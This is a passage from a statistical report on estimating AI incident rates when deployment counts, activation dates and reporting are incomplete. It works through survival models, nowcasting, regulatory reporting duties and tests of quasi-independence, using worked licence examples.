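| log-logistic | 76% | 567 weeks | 207 to 1.8 trillion weeks |
| Weibull | 98% | 193 weeks | 150 to 432 weeks |

Depending on the distribution family, the reports cover almost every reaction that will ever happen or miss 40% of them. Leroy and colleagues considered the Weibull distribution a reasonable candidate because it came closest to the reverse-time estimate. However, Seaman and colleagues warn that an analyst can check the fit only over the range of times in the data. These percentages also refer only to patients who will eventually have the reaction, and the reports contain no information about how many treated patients never will.

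Seaman and colleagues had the same difficulty with early COVID-19 deaths. They used 304 deaths with known dates of first symptoms to estimate how long people who die of the disease survive after falling ill. The estimated share still alive after 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%, depending on which of two distributions and which form of the likelihood they chose. When they compared the two distributions only on deaths within 31 days, the curves were much closer together.

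Part of that spread came from the assumed growth rate of the epidemic. With a gamma distribution, the mean delay was 19 days when they estimated the growth rate from the data, at 0.11 a day, and 36 days when they fixed it at a previously published 0.14. With faster growth, a larger share of infections is recent, so more of the long delays have not yet been observed. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* also finds that truncation distorts estimates most while an epidemic is growing. An AI product whose customer base doubles every few months should have the same problem.

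Flat likelihoods can also prevent the software from finding an estimate. Leroy and colleagues simulated samples of 100 reports in which only 25% of reactions would occur within the longest observable time. With a Weibull distribution whose hazard fell over time, the fit failed in about 30% of runs, compared with about 1% when 80% of reactions would occur within that time. In the licence example, only 21% of deployments have an incident within twelve months of activation, which is below the lowest share they tested.

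### Licences that nobody will ever activate

Knowing the sales figure does not fully solve the problem. The likelihood for the 1,000 licences assumed that every buyer eventually starts using the product, but some buyers lose interest for good. If π is the share of licences that will ever go into use, a silent licence contributes

1 − π × P(X + T ≤ T0)

and the expected number of failures is N × π × P(X + T ≤ T0). A low incident rate among many deployments then produces the same count as a high rate among few.

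Every pair in the table predicts 92 failures from 1,000 licences, with the activation rate among eventual users fixed at 0.1 a month. The relative likelihood compares how well the pairs fit the failure dates, assuming that every licence really does go into use eventually.

| Share ever activated | Incident rate a month | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.020 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.044 | 0.80 |
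| 33% | 0.075 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.115 | 0.04 |

The first two rows fit the data almost equally well, although the incident rate more than doubles between them. If the analyst leaves π free, the failure count goes towards estimating π and only the dates are left to estimate the incident rate, so the standard error returns to about 0.036. Sales figures still set a lower bound on the rate, because deployments cannot outnumber licences.

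For rare incidents the two quantities become practically inseparable. When the incident rate δ is small, the expected number of failures is close to

N × π × δ × (average months since activation, per licence that will ever be used)

and the timing of the failures hardly depends on δ at all. Only the product πδ is then identifiable. Suppose a vendor sells 10,000 licences. If buyers eventually use all of them and the incident rate is 0.001 a month, the vendor should see about 50 failures in a year. If buyers use only half and the rate is 0.002, the vendor should also see about 50. The average time in use before an incident differs between the two cases by about six hours. Detecting that difference would take roughly 450,000 failures, even with the activation rate known exactly.

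Asking buyers is far more effective. If a random survey of 200 buyers finds that 60% use the product or plan to, the 95% interval for π is about 53% to 67%. This adds only about 11% either way to the uncertainty in the incident rate. However, the survey would have to reach buyers who gave up on the product, and they may be the least willing to answer. Stated plans are also weaker evidence than actual use.

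### Estimating N from the spacing of failures

Software engineers have tried to estimate N in a different way. The Jelinski–Moranda model assumes that a program has N hidden faults, each causing failures at the same rate φ until testers find and remove it. After testers remove j faults, N − j remain, so the time to the next failure is exponentially distributed with rate φ(N − j). The gaps between failures should therefore lengthen as testers remove faults, at a speed that depends on N.

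The model can be applied to AI by treating each deployment as a fault and no longer counting it after its first incident, just as a fault is no longer counted once it is removed. If four incidents come after gaps of 2, 3, 3 and 4 weeks, the gaps are lengthening, and the best estimate of the number of deployments, N, is 7. If the same gaps come in the opposite order, the best estimate is infinity.

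The exact condition is a long-established result, which Berchenko (2026), in *Nuisance structure and the detection boundary for population size*, proves again in a short form. Number the gaps X from j = 0 to m − 1, where m is the number of failures, and calculate the average of j weighted by the length of each gap:

W = Σ j X_j / Σ X_j

The estimate of N is infinite when W is at most (m − 1)/2, the value W would have if all the gaps were equal. In the example, that value is 1.5. W is 1.75 for the first order and 1.25 for the second, so the estimate is infinite for the second order.

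An infinite estimate is common even with many failures. Berchenko shows that its probability is approximately

Φ(−m^(3/2) / (√12 × N))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a program with 10,000 faults of which testers have found 1,000, this gives 18%. If 1,000 deployments had all started on the same day and 92 had failed, it would be about 40%. That is close to the 50% that would apply if the supply really were unlimited, so an infinite estimate is not evidence of a huge number of deployments. A typical 95% confidence set in this case would run from about 160 deployments to infinity.

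The number of failures needed to tell a finite population of size N from an unlimited one grows in proportion to N^(2/3), so a population eight times larger requires about four times as many failures. This scaling doesn't give a specific threshold for the number of failures needed.

Berchenko also considers testing whose intensity drifts over time at an unknown rate. This drift can look like the early, roughly linear part of the slowdown, so the analyst has to look for a slight curvature instead. The required number of failures then grows as N^(4/5). With 1,000 of 10,000 faults found, allowing for drift reduces the expected signal of depletion from about 0.9 standard errors to about 0.01.

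New activations cause this kind of drift, and it is usually strong. In the 1,000-licence example, the gaps between incidents get shorter throughout the first year because buyers activate licences faster than incidents remove them from the count. The Jelinski–Moranda model would therefore almost always give an infinite estimate of N. The model suits a fixed set of deployments that all started together, such as an agent that a company switched on at every branch on the same day.

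When an estimate is infinite, some analysts impose a maximum or add a prior distribution. Berchenko argues that this creates no information and hides the difficulty, particularly if the analyst does not report the prior. Measuring the intensity of testing is much more useful, because the analyst then does not have to estimate its trend. The equivalent for AI deployments would be a monthly count of active systems, but an analyst with that count would already have the denominator.

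### Reconstructing units from returned failures

Manufacturers often keep good records of returned units but none of the others. Ye and Tang developed their data-augmentation algorithm for this situation. It repeatedly fills in the hidden lifetimes of unreturned units and refits the model. This gives estimates of the lifetime parameters and their information matrix, which is used to calculate standard errors. The algorithm also estimates the distribution of installation times without assuming a parametric family. They demonstrated it on data from a company with many physical assets.

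Unseen deployments can be filled in by letting each observed failure stand for several deployments. At an incident rate of 0.02 a month, a deployment activated in month 3 has a 16% chance of failing by month 12. Each observed failure of such a deployment therefore represents about six deployments, five of them unseen. If the failed deployment was activated in month 11, it represents about fifty, because only about 2% of deployments fail in their first month. Weighting the observed activation dates this way corrects for early activations being more likely to appear in the data.

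However, the number of deployments filled in depends directly on the model. If the incident rate is 0.01 instead, the failure from month 3 represents almost twelve deployments. An error in the rate therefore causes an error in the reconstructed population, and there is little information in the failures alone to correct it.

A reconstruction of this kind can also estimate only the number of deployments up to the cut-off date, not the number of licences sold, because a licence that nobody has activated cannot produce a failure. For the 1,000 licences, the target would be the 699 activated by month 12. This is the more useful denominator for an incident rate, but the wide uncertainty of the truncated likelihood carries over to the estimate.

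### Substitutes for N

Even rough outside information on N therefore helps more than a better algorithm. The effect of an error in N is also predictable. With the activation rate known, the 92 failures imply an incident rate of 0.044 a month if N is 500, 0.020 if it is 1,000, and about 0.0096 if it is 2,000. For rare incidents, the rate is inversely proportional to N, so using twice the true N halves the estimated rate.

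Company filings and earnings announcements are the best starting point for products sold by the seat. Their main weakness is that they give totals, while the likelihood requires the number of licences sold on each date. A total of 30 million seats, such as Microsoft's in July 2026, includes both seats bought years ago and seats bought the week before. The differences between successive quarterly totals help, although they show sales minus cancellations. If a company publishes only revenue, dividing it by the list price underestimates the number of seats when large customers get discounts.

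Surveys of organisations can measure use directly, unlike sales figures. But asking firms whether they use AI gives a count of firms, not deployments, and one firm may have a single deployment or several hundred. Respondents may also not know which vendor's model is inside the software they use. Surveys are therefore most useful for estimating the activated share, as in the example of 200 buyers, while the total comes from sales figures.

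For open-weight models, downloads are often the only count available. Automated systems may inflate this count by fetching the same file every time they start. Correcting for this requires knowing the number of running copies per download, which is equivalent to knowing the number of deployments.

The deepfake study by Abraham and colleagues had even less data, since many users of these tools are anonymous. It measured exposure by counting GitHub stars, discounted with a 24-month half-life. Stars are a weak proxy for use, because someone can star a project without running it, or make deepfakes through a commercial website without ever visiting GitHub.

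Abraham and colleagues repeated the analysis with half-lives of 6 and 12 months and still found a lasting shift from few incidents to many, after adjusting for exposure and media attention. They dated the shift to March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. This check supports the existence of a shift but not any particular rate, because the rate depends on the half-life. If people give stars at a steady pace, a half-life of 6 months produces a total a quarter as large as one of 24 months does, and so a rate per star four times as high. Abraham and colleagues interpret the results as describing how reporting changed relative to the availability of tools, not as measuring risk.

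A poor proxy can still show a trend if it stays in proportion to the true number of deployments. Suppose there are always 50 running copies of a model for every 1,000 downloads. An analyst who does not know this ratio cannot calculate the incident rate per running copy, but can tell whether it has doubled, because the ratio cancels when one year's incidents per download are divided by another's. The comparison fails if the ratio changes, for instance because companies start to download a model once and share it internally. Downloads would then grow more slowly than deployments, and the model would appear to be getting more dangerous even if its incident rate had not changed.

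Even when the amount of use is measured, a trend in the failure rate can be unclear if there are few incidents. Abraham and colleagues studied driverless cars in California, where companies must report autonomous miles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the news-based AI Incident Database barely changed, while the rate per million miles fell. They attribute the difference to growing deployment, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

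## Correcting for incidents reported late or never

The calculations so far assume that the analyst learns of every failure on the day it happens. But a report can take months to reach a regulator or a public database, and many incidents never reach either. Late reports are easier to correct for than missing ones, because an analyst can measure how long reports take to arrive.

### Reports still on their way

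Let Y be the reporting delay, the time from an incident to the day its report reaches the analyst. A failure is then in the data only if

X + T + Y ≤ T0

and a silent licence contributes P(X + T + Y > T0) to the likelihood. The licence may be unused, running without an incident, or already failed with the report still to come. A licence with a report contributes f_X(x) f_T(t) f_Y(y), provided that Y is independent of the other two times. Stochastic EM only has to draw a third time for each silent licence, as it did for the telecommunications returns.

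Suppose the reporting delays in the 1,000-licence example are exponential with a mean of three months. By month 12 the analyst has heard of only 61 of the 92 failures. Treating the other 31 licences as free of incidents lowers the estimated rate from 0.020 to about 0.013 a month, even if the analyst knows the activation rate.

Most of the missing reports concern recent incidents. By the cut-off, the analyst has reports of 7.5 of the about 9.7 incidents that happen in month 8, but only 1.8 of the 11.9 in month 12. The reported count peaks in month 8 and then drops steeply, although the true count rises all year. Moving the cut-off date moves the drop with it, so the latest months always look safer than they were.

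Right truncation also makes the delays in the data misleadingly short. In the example, the 61 visible delays average 1.8 months instead of 3. The reverse-time method corrects for this if the records go back far enough to include the long delays.

### Scaling up recent counts

Nowcasting corrects recent counts by dividing each one by the share of reports expected to have arrived so far. In the example below, which uses invented counts, 40% of reports arrive by the end of the month of the incident, 70% by the end of the next month, 90% a month later, and all of them a month after that. The analyst looks at the data at the end of June.

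| Month of incident | Reports so far (invented) | Share expected by now | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 21 | 100% | 21 |
| April | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| May | 16 | 70% | 23 |
| June | 10 | 40% | 25 |

The raw counts fall by half between March and June, while the corrected counts rise slightly. The rise is weak evidence that the product is getting worse, because the June figure is based on only ten reports. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval for the underlying monthly number of incidents is about 13 to 32 in March and 12 to 46 in June.

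Scaling the counts also fails for a month with no reports, since zero divided by 40% is still zero. A better method is to leave the counts unchanged and multiply the exposure by the share of incidents expected to have been reported. A June with no reports then counts as 40% of a month's evidence, and the underlying number of incidents could still plausibly be as high as 9.

To estimate the delay distribution, an analyst needs to know when each incident first appeared in the database. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find that date when the database doesn't keep it. ACLED, which records political violence and protest around the world, overwrites an event's timestamp whenever someone edits the entry. The researchers therefore downloaded a copy every week for almost a year and compared each copy with the one before.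 For the week of 17 June 2024, the copy from 30 June had 445 African events and the copy from December had 870.

They also found that deadlier events enter the database sooner. If the same holds for AI, a correction based on reporting delays for serious incidents would be too small for minor ones. An analyst should estimate the delay separately for each kind of incident where there is enough data.

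The method also assumes that reporting speed is stable. If a new legal deadline raised the share of June reports arriving by the end of the month from 40% to 80%, the same 25 incidents would produce 20 reports instead of 10. An analyst who still divided by 40% would get a nowcast of 50 instead of 25, only because reports arrived faster.

Reporting delays for AI incidents vary widely. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, but a median of one day for deepfake incidents after 2021. The vehicle mean is a poor guide to the typical delay. The log-normal curve they fitted, if its unit is days, implies a median of about 17 days, with 18% of reports taking more than six months and 12% more than a year. They measured delay as report date minus incident date, and the 75 vehicle incidents had 565 reports in total, so follow-up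 articles may account for some of the longest delays.

The nowcast adjusted only the most recent six months of vehicle data, which, under the fitted curve, leaves out a substantial number of late reports. Scaling also could not change the 57% of months in the vehicle series that had no incidents.

### Reports that never come

If only a fraction r of incidents is ever reported, and reporting does not depend on when the incident happens, the expected number of visible failures becomes N × r × P(X + T ≤ T0). If r is one half, the analyst of the 1,000 licences sees 46 failures instead of 92. An analyst who knows the activation rate but assumes full reporting would then estimate an incident rate of about 0.0096 a month, or roughly r times the true 0.020.

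If deployments keep running after an unreported incident and the rate δ is constant, the time to the first reported incident has a hazard of exactly rδ.

An analyst cannot estimate r from the dates of the failures, because a random half of the failures has the same spread of dates as all of them. In the likelihood, r plays the same role as π, the share of licences that buyers ever activate. When some licences are never activated and some failures are never reported, the likelihood contains only the product πr, so an analyst could not distinguish a product that half the buyers use, with every incident reported, from one that all of them use, with half the incidents reported.

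If the reporting rate r is constant, it cancels out of trends and comparisons between products. But r probably rises after a scandal. If it goes from 10% to 20%, the estimated incident rate doubles even if the product hasn't changed.

Estimating r requires a second source of incidents. Suppose a regulator knows of 60 incidents, an insurer knows of 50, and 30 are on both lists. The regulator knows of 30 of the insurer's 50 incidents, or 60%, so the estimated total is 60/0.6, or 100. This method works only if incidents known to the insurer are no more likely than others to reach the regulator. Serious incidents tend to reach both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

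In fields with long-established reporting, r can be high. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. At least ten other systems supplement the main one. For most purposes, ignoring the missing 9% would hardly matter.

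No comparable figure exists for AI agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* drew on 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidate records. It warns against using the duplicates to estimate how many events remained undisclosed, because the sources overlap and nobody sampled them at random.

### Press reports compared with mandatory reports

Driverless cars in California offer a rare chance to check press-based data against better records. Companies that test them on public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for the period from January 2019 to February 2025.

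| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Incidents a month, AI Incident Database | 0 to 4 |
| Collisions a month, DMV | 0 to 22 |
| Correlation between the monthly counts | 0.123 |
| Highest correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.199 |
| Months in which both series gave the same phase | 15.3% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 9.7% |

A correlation of 0.123 means that one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Late reporting does not explain the mismatch. Assuming that the press lags by two months gave the strongest correlation, but even that was not statistically significant.

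The phases are six stages that Abraham and colleagues use to describe how a type of incident develops, from no known occurrence through rapid expansion to rare and mitigated. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

This poor result is partly due to sparse press data. The AI Incident Database had no incidents in 54% of the months, and those months fell in a phase that the DMV series never entered, so the two series could have agreed in at most 46% of months. But they matched in only about 13 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

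The paper counts 85 months, although its dates span 74, and it gives a minimum of zero DMV collisions while stating that every month had at least one. These minor inconsistencies don't change the overall findings.

The ratio of the two counts does not estimate r because the sources cover different events. The DMV reports describe collisions in California, while the press-based entries also include incidents elsewhere and some that were not collisions, such as a navigation app's directions during a wildfire.

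More worryingly, reported incidents can rise while actual incidents fall. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions in the DMV data fell to almost zero, but the AI Incident Database showed a rise over the same period, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to heavy press coverage. Dividing by a constant r cannot correct this error because it leaves the direction of the trend unchanged.

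A survival model fitted to press reports would estimate how long deployments go before they get into the news. If press interest doubled a year after a batch of licences went into use, the fitted hazard would rise at that point, and the analyst might conclude that the product deteriorates with age. A Weibull shape or a trend estimated from press reports alone therefore deserves little trust. This evidence comes only from driverless cars, which attract a lot of coverage. Incidents involving less visible products, such as hiring software, could well be reported less often and more erratically.

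Press reports may be more useful for dating deployments than for counting failures. By reading the entries, Abraham and colleagues identified Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023. They already had the DMV data, so this was not a blind test. A survival model could take activation dates from such articles and incident counts from mandatory reports.

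### Which reporting duties are in force

Mandatory incident reports exist for few AI products. The main AI-specific reporting duties in the EU and the US as of December 2026 are below.

| Duty | Who must report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | in force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | providers of high-risk AI systems | probably no practical effect until December 2027 |
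| California's SB 53 | a handful of frontier developers | in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | a handful of frontier developers | starts in 2027 |

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with Article 55, according to the consolidated law in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

The start date of Article 73 has changed, and sources disagree about the new one. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

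The regulation did not give Article 73 a new date, so Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists the reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, applies the later dates to reporting as well in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The bank's reading makes more practical sense, because a duty to report on high-risk systems covers little until the rules defining those systems take effect.

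Even then, the rules will cover only some systems and incidents. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights, so a cancer missed by an imaging tool would not normally have to be reported under it.

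Reporting deadlines limit only part of the delay between an incident and its report. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a provider generally has 15 days to report a serious incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Each period starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital takes four months to tell the provider about an incident, the provider can report it more than four months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

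SB 53 and the RAISE Act are narrower still. Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that these laws cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control, and don't require anyone to publish the reports. The EU authorities that receive reports have no mandate to combine or publish them either. An outside analyst may therefore see none of this information.

None of the four duties appears to require exposure figures or activation dates. Neither appears in the Commission's draft rules on deadlines and investigations. Regulators can ask for exposure figures, as California does by requiring driverless-car companies to report their autonomous miles every year as well as their collisions. The EU could do something similar for other systems through the template for providers' post-market monitoring plans, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. A line in the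 template for the number of systems in active use each month would supply the missing denominator for failure rates.

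## When activation and risk are related

Even with complete and prompt reporting, the estimates would depend on the assumption that the activation delay X and the time to incident T are independent, meaning that systems activated late are as risky once in use as those activated early.

Ye and Ng accept the assumption for light bulbs, televisions and computers, but not for seasonal goods such as heaters, fans and air purifiers. A heater sold in summer lasts longer than one sold in winter because its owner hardly uses it for the first few months. They add that a long wait before sale may damage a product. Measuring a heater's life in hours of running instead of months would correct for the season of sale, but not for damage in storage.

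AI software does not deteriorate before activation, although a system activated later may run a newer version of the model. The risk of failure could easily vary with the time of year, however. A tutoring tool that a school activates in July would mislead few pupils before September because few would be using it.

### Why early and late starters might differ

Riskier uses may take longer to approve. A bank might let staff summarise meetings with an AI agent within days, but spend a year deciding whether the same agent may assess loans. Deployments that start later would then have a higher incident rate. This is conjecture, since no published study appears to compare approval times with later incident rates for AI. NHS hospitals had to take many more steps before using their X-ray tools than HMRC staff did before using Copilot, but this compares different products, and the independence assumption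 is about licences for the same product.

*Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* (Sondhi, 2022) describes a closer parallel in medicine, where cancer patients enter a database when they have a genomic test. Some have the test only after their disease has worsened and standard treatments have run out, so patients who enter late tend to die sooner.

Cautious buyers may start late and then supervise the system closely, which would give late starters the lower rate. This is also conjecture. Some evidence links supervision to users' experience, but not to their start dates. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from Anthropic's data, that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users did so more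 often. If less supervision leads to more incidents, the incident rate would rise with time since activation. A Weibull distribution for T can represent such a rise, and X and T could still be independent.

Eager buyers may use the product more heavily. The evidence for this is better, though indirect. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that early adopters were disproportionately male and that the gap later narrowed greatly, so early and late users differed as groups. The earliest users were also still the heaviest users in 2025. Part of their lead may come from experience, because OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that groups of users become more active over time.

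Heavier use leads to more incidents per month even if every query carries the same risk, so measuring exposure in queries instead of months would remove this kind of dependence. The ChatGPT figures also describe when people joined a consumer service, not how long purchased licences go unused before their first use.

### Two kinds of buyer

Suppose a vendor sells 1,000 licences on one day and an analyst looks at the data after 12 months. Half the licences go to eager buyers, who activate at a rate of 0.2 a month and have incidents at a rate of 0.035 a month. The other half go to cautious buyers, whose rates are 0.05 and 0.005. X and T are independent within each group but related across the whole batch, because eager buyers tend to activate sooner and have incidents sooner.

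| Buyers | Licences | Activated by month 12 | Deployment-months | Failures | Still unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 500 | 455 | 3,183 | 111 | 45 |
| Cautious | 500 | 226 | 1,457 | 7 | 274 |
| All | 1,000 | 680 | 4,641 | 119 | 320 |

Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

An analyst who knows every activation date would divide 119 failures by 4,641 deployment-months and get a pooled rate of 0.0256 a month. The average rate over all 1,000 licences is 0.020. The pooled rate is higher because eager buyers, who hold half of the licences, account for 69% of the exposure.

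The gap is much larger for the licences that are still unused, most of which belong to cautious buyers. Once in use, they would have an average incident rate of

(45.4 × 0.035 + 274.4 × 0.005) / 319.8 ≈ 0.0093 a month

so applying the pooled rate to them overstates their risk nearly threefold. The pooled rate is still a correct description of the past year's use. It is the wrong figure for an insurer about to cover the buyers who have not started yet.

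If the risky uses start late, the error is in the opposite direction. The table shows what happens if the two groups swap incident rates and keep their activation rates.

| Incident rate a month | Early starters riskier | Late starters riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, with every activation date known | 0.0256 | 0.0129 |
| Average over all licences | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Licences still unused at month 12 | 0.0093 | 0.031 |

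In the second case, the unused licences have a failure rate 2.4 times the pooled rate. A regulator who judged the product by its first year would underestimate the risk in its second year.

An outside analyst, who learns activation dates only from failures, makes a different error. Suppose early starters are riskier and the analyst fits the usual model of two independent exponential distributions to the expected data. The fitted activation rate is about 0.18 and the fitted incident rate about 0.018. Eager buyers produce 94% of the failures, so the fitted activation rate is close to theirs. The model implies that buyers have activated nearly 890 licences by month 12, but the true number is 680. This overestimates exposure and lowers the fitted incident rate below even the average over all licences.

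The two errors almost cancel in a short-term forecast. At the cut-off date, the running deployments produce about 13 first incidents a month, and the fitted model predicts about 14. The analyst could therefore check the forecast against the next few months of data and find nothing wrong.

With full activation records, an analyst can look for the problem by grouping licences by start date. These are the expected results when early starters are riskier:

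| Activated | Licences | Average incident rate at activation | Failures by month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| months 0 to 4 | 366 | 0.028 | 87 |
| months 4 to 8 | 198 | 0.024 | 26 |
| months 8 to 12 | 116 | 0.019 | 5 |
| not yet | 320 | 0.009 | 0 |

The rate falls from each group to the next, but this would be hard to confirm. The third group had only five failures, so the upper end of the 95% interval for its rate is seven times the lower end. The largest drop is to the unused licences, which have had no chance to fail.

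### Testing the failed licences for dependence

An outside analyst knows both times, x and t, only for the failed licences. An ordinary correlation between them is misleading because late starters appear in the data only if they fail quickly, so they seem to fail sooner even when X and T are independent. Seaman and colleagues describe the same effect in COVID-19 deaths recorded by 5 April 2020. Among those deaths, people who fell ill on 31 March survived for less time on average than people who fell ill on 20 March, whether or not the disease had changed.

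Statisticians therefore test for quasi-independence, which is independence within the region where both times can be observed. For failed licences, it means that the joint density has the form

f(x, t) = a(x) b(t) for all x + t ≤ T0

where a and b can be any two functions. They do not have to be the true densities of X and T. Choi, Tsai and Paik (2018), in *A general class of quasi-independence tests for left-truncated right-censored data*, credit an earlier paper by Tsai, from 1990, with the observation that standard methods for truncated data need only this weaker condition.

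That earlier paper also introduced the best-known test, conditional Kendall's tau. Ordinary Kendall's tau scores each pair of units +1 if the unit with the longer delay also has the longer time to incident, and −1 if it has the shorter one. The average score is near zero when delay and time to incident are unrelated. The conditional version uses only comparable pairs, in which both failures would still have been visible if the two units had swapped their times to incident. For failed licences, a pair is comparable if its longer delay plus its longer time to incident is at most T0.

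This example uses four failed licences and a cut-off of 12 months. The licences' delays and times to incident are (1, 9) for A, (2, 2) for B, (5, 5) for C and (8, 3) for D.

| Pair | Longer delay + longer time to incident | Comparable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 + 9 = 11 | yes | −1 |
| A and C | 5 + 9 = 14 | no | −1 |
| A and D | 8 + 9 = 17 | no | −1 |
| B and C | 5 + 5 = 10 | yes | +1 |
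| B and D | 8 + 3 = 11 | yes | +1 |
| C and D | 8 + 5 = 13 | no | −1 |

Ordinary Kendall's tau averages all six scores and gives −0.33, as if licences that started later failed sooner. Averaging only the three comparable pairs gives +0.33. Four licences are far too few to support a conclusion, but they show how the cut-off date can reverse the apparent relationship.

Most software for this test expects left-truncated data, so the analyst has to reverse time, as in the analysis of the AIDS data. The condition x + t ≤ T0 is the same as x ≤ T0 − t, so x replaces the truncation time and T0 − t replaces the event time. This flips the sign of the result. Entering the activation date and the incident date instead would be a mistake, because the licence problem concerns the gap between them. *A kernel test for quasi-independence* (Fernández, Ditzhaus and colleagues, 2020) points out that quasi-independence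 of two dates is different from independence between the first date and the gap that follows it.

Conditional Kendall's tau works best when T consistently rises or falls with X. It can miss a seasonal pattern like that of the heaters, where the lifetime goes up and down with the month of sale, because the positive and negative scores cancel. Fernández and colleagues propose a kernel test for such cases. It measures how far the joint distribution departs from a product of two functions at each point of the observable region and takes a weighted average of these departures. The departures could cancel under a single choice of weights, so the test searches a very large family of weight functions for the one that gives the largest result. The analyst recalculates the statistic many times with random signs attached to the observations to find out how large a result chance could produce.

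Fernández and colleagues compared the tests on simulated data with 50% censoring. The table shows how often each test detected a real dependence.

| Correlation parameter | Sample size | Kernel test | Conditional Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 42% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 63% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 86% | 74% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 100% | 92% |

The kernel test did better throughout, even though the dependence in these simulations ran in one direction. With 100 observations, about the number of failures in the licence examples, it still failed to detect the weaker dependence more than half the time.

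The tests also gave conflicting results on real data. In a study of 1,186 pregnancies, women joined at different stages, and only 9.4% of the records ended in a miscarriage. The kernel test detected a relationship between the time of joining and the time of miscarriage (p = 0.014), while conditional Kendall's tau did not (p = 0.71). Specialists had already identified such a relationship and attributed it to the study's design. In the transfusion data that Lagakos and colleagues had analysed with the reverse-time method, six of seven tests rejected quasi-independence. The date of infection and the incubation time were therefore probably related, although statisticians have often used this data set to illustrate methods that assume they are not.

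### What a passed test leaves open

Both tests would probably miss the problem in the example of eager and cautious buyers, because almost all the failures come from eager buyers, among whom X and T are independent. The true value of conditional Kendall's tau for the failed licences is only about 0.001, but with 119 failures the estimate would typically vary by more than 0.06 by chance. The analyst would reject quasi-independence in about 5% of such data sets, which is the test's false-alarm rate. Yet the dependence makes the pooled rate nearly three times too high for the unused licences.

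Collecting more failures would help with the small value of tau, but not with licences outside the observable region. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical licences, 301 are still unused at month 12. Suppose that any licence activated after that date has an incident rate of 0.2 a month, ten times the 0.02 that the analyst expects from the earlier licences. The first year's failures and the likelihood would be unchanged. X and T would be quasi-independent within the window, so no test could detect the dependence with any amount of first-year data.

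*Nonidentifiability in the presence of factorization for truncated data* (2019) derives a condition that is weaker than quasi-independence but still enough to estimate one of the two distributions, though not the other. A matching condition allows only the other to be estimated, and quasi-independence requires both conditions. If a test does not reject quasi-independence, the analyst cannot tell which condition holds, so the estimate for T could still be wrong, even within the window. The paper contrasts this with the common belief that truncation, unlike censoring, requires no unverifiable assumptions.

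A rejection is more useful, because it shows that the standard estimates are unsafe and that the analyst should look for the cause.

### Adjusting for the kind of buyer

If the analyst knows what makes some buyers both early and risky, the simplest remedy is to estimate the failure rate separately for each kind of buyer. This assumes that entry time and survival time are unrelated among people with the same characteristics, even if they are related overall. Sondhi calls this assumption conditionally independent left truncation. For licences, the characteristics might be the buyer's industry, size and intended use.

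If the analyst in the two-group example knew activation dates and buyer types, they could divide 111 failures by 3,183 deployment-months for eager buyers and 7 by 1,457 for cautious ones, recovering the true rates of 0.035 and 0.005. To check whether the characteristics explain all of the dependence, Sondhi suggests adding entry time as a predictor in a Cox model, a standard regression for hazards. If entry time still predicts survival, some dependence remains. Like the other tests, this check uses only units that the analyst can observe, so it can miss dependence involving unobserved units.

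Combining the group rates into an overall rate requires each group's share of the licences sold, which the failure records don't show. In the example, eager licences make up 94% of failures but 50% of sales. Sondhi therefore requires a reference sample unaffected by truncation, such as the patients in a clinical trial in the medical setting. A classifier estimates the probability that each record comes from the reference sample, given the record's characteristics, and the analyst uses this probability to reweight the truncated data.

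A vendor's breakdown of sales by type of buyer would serve the same purpose for licences. Weighting the two rates equally gives 0.020, the average over all licences, while weighting them by the mix of buyers among the unused licences gives 0.0093.

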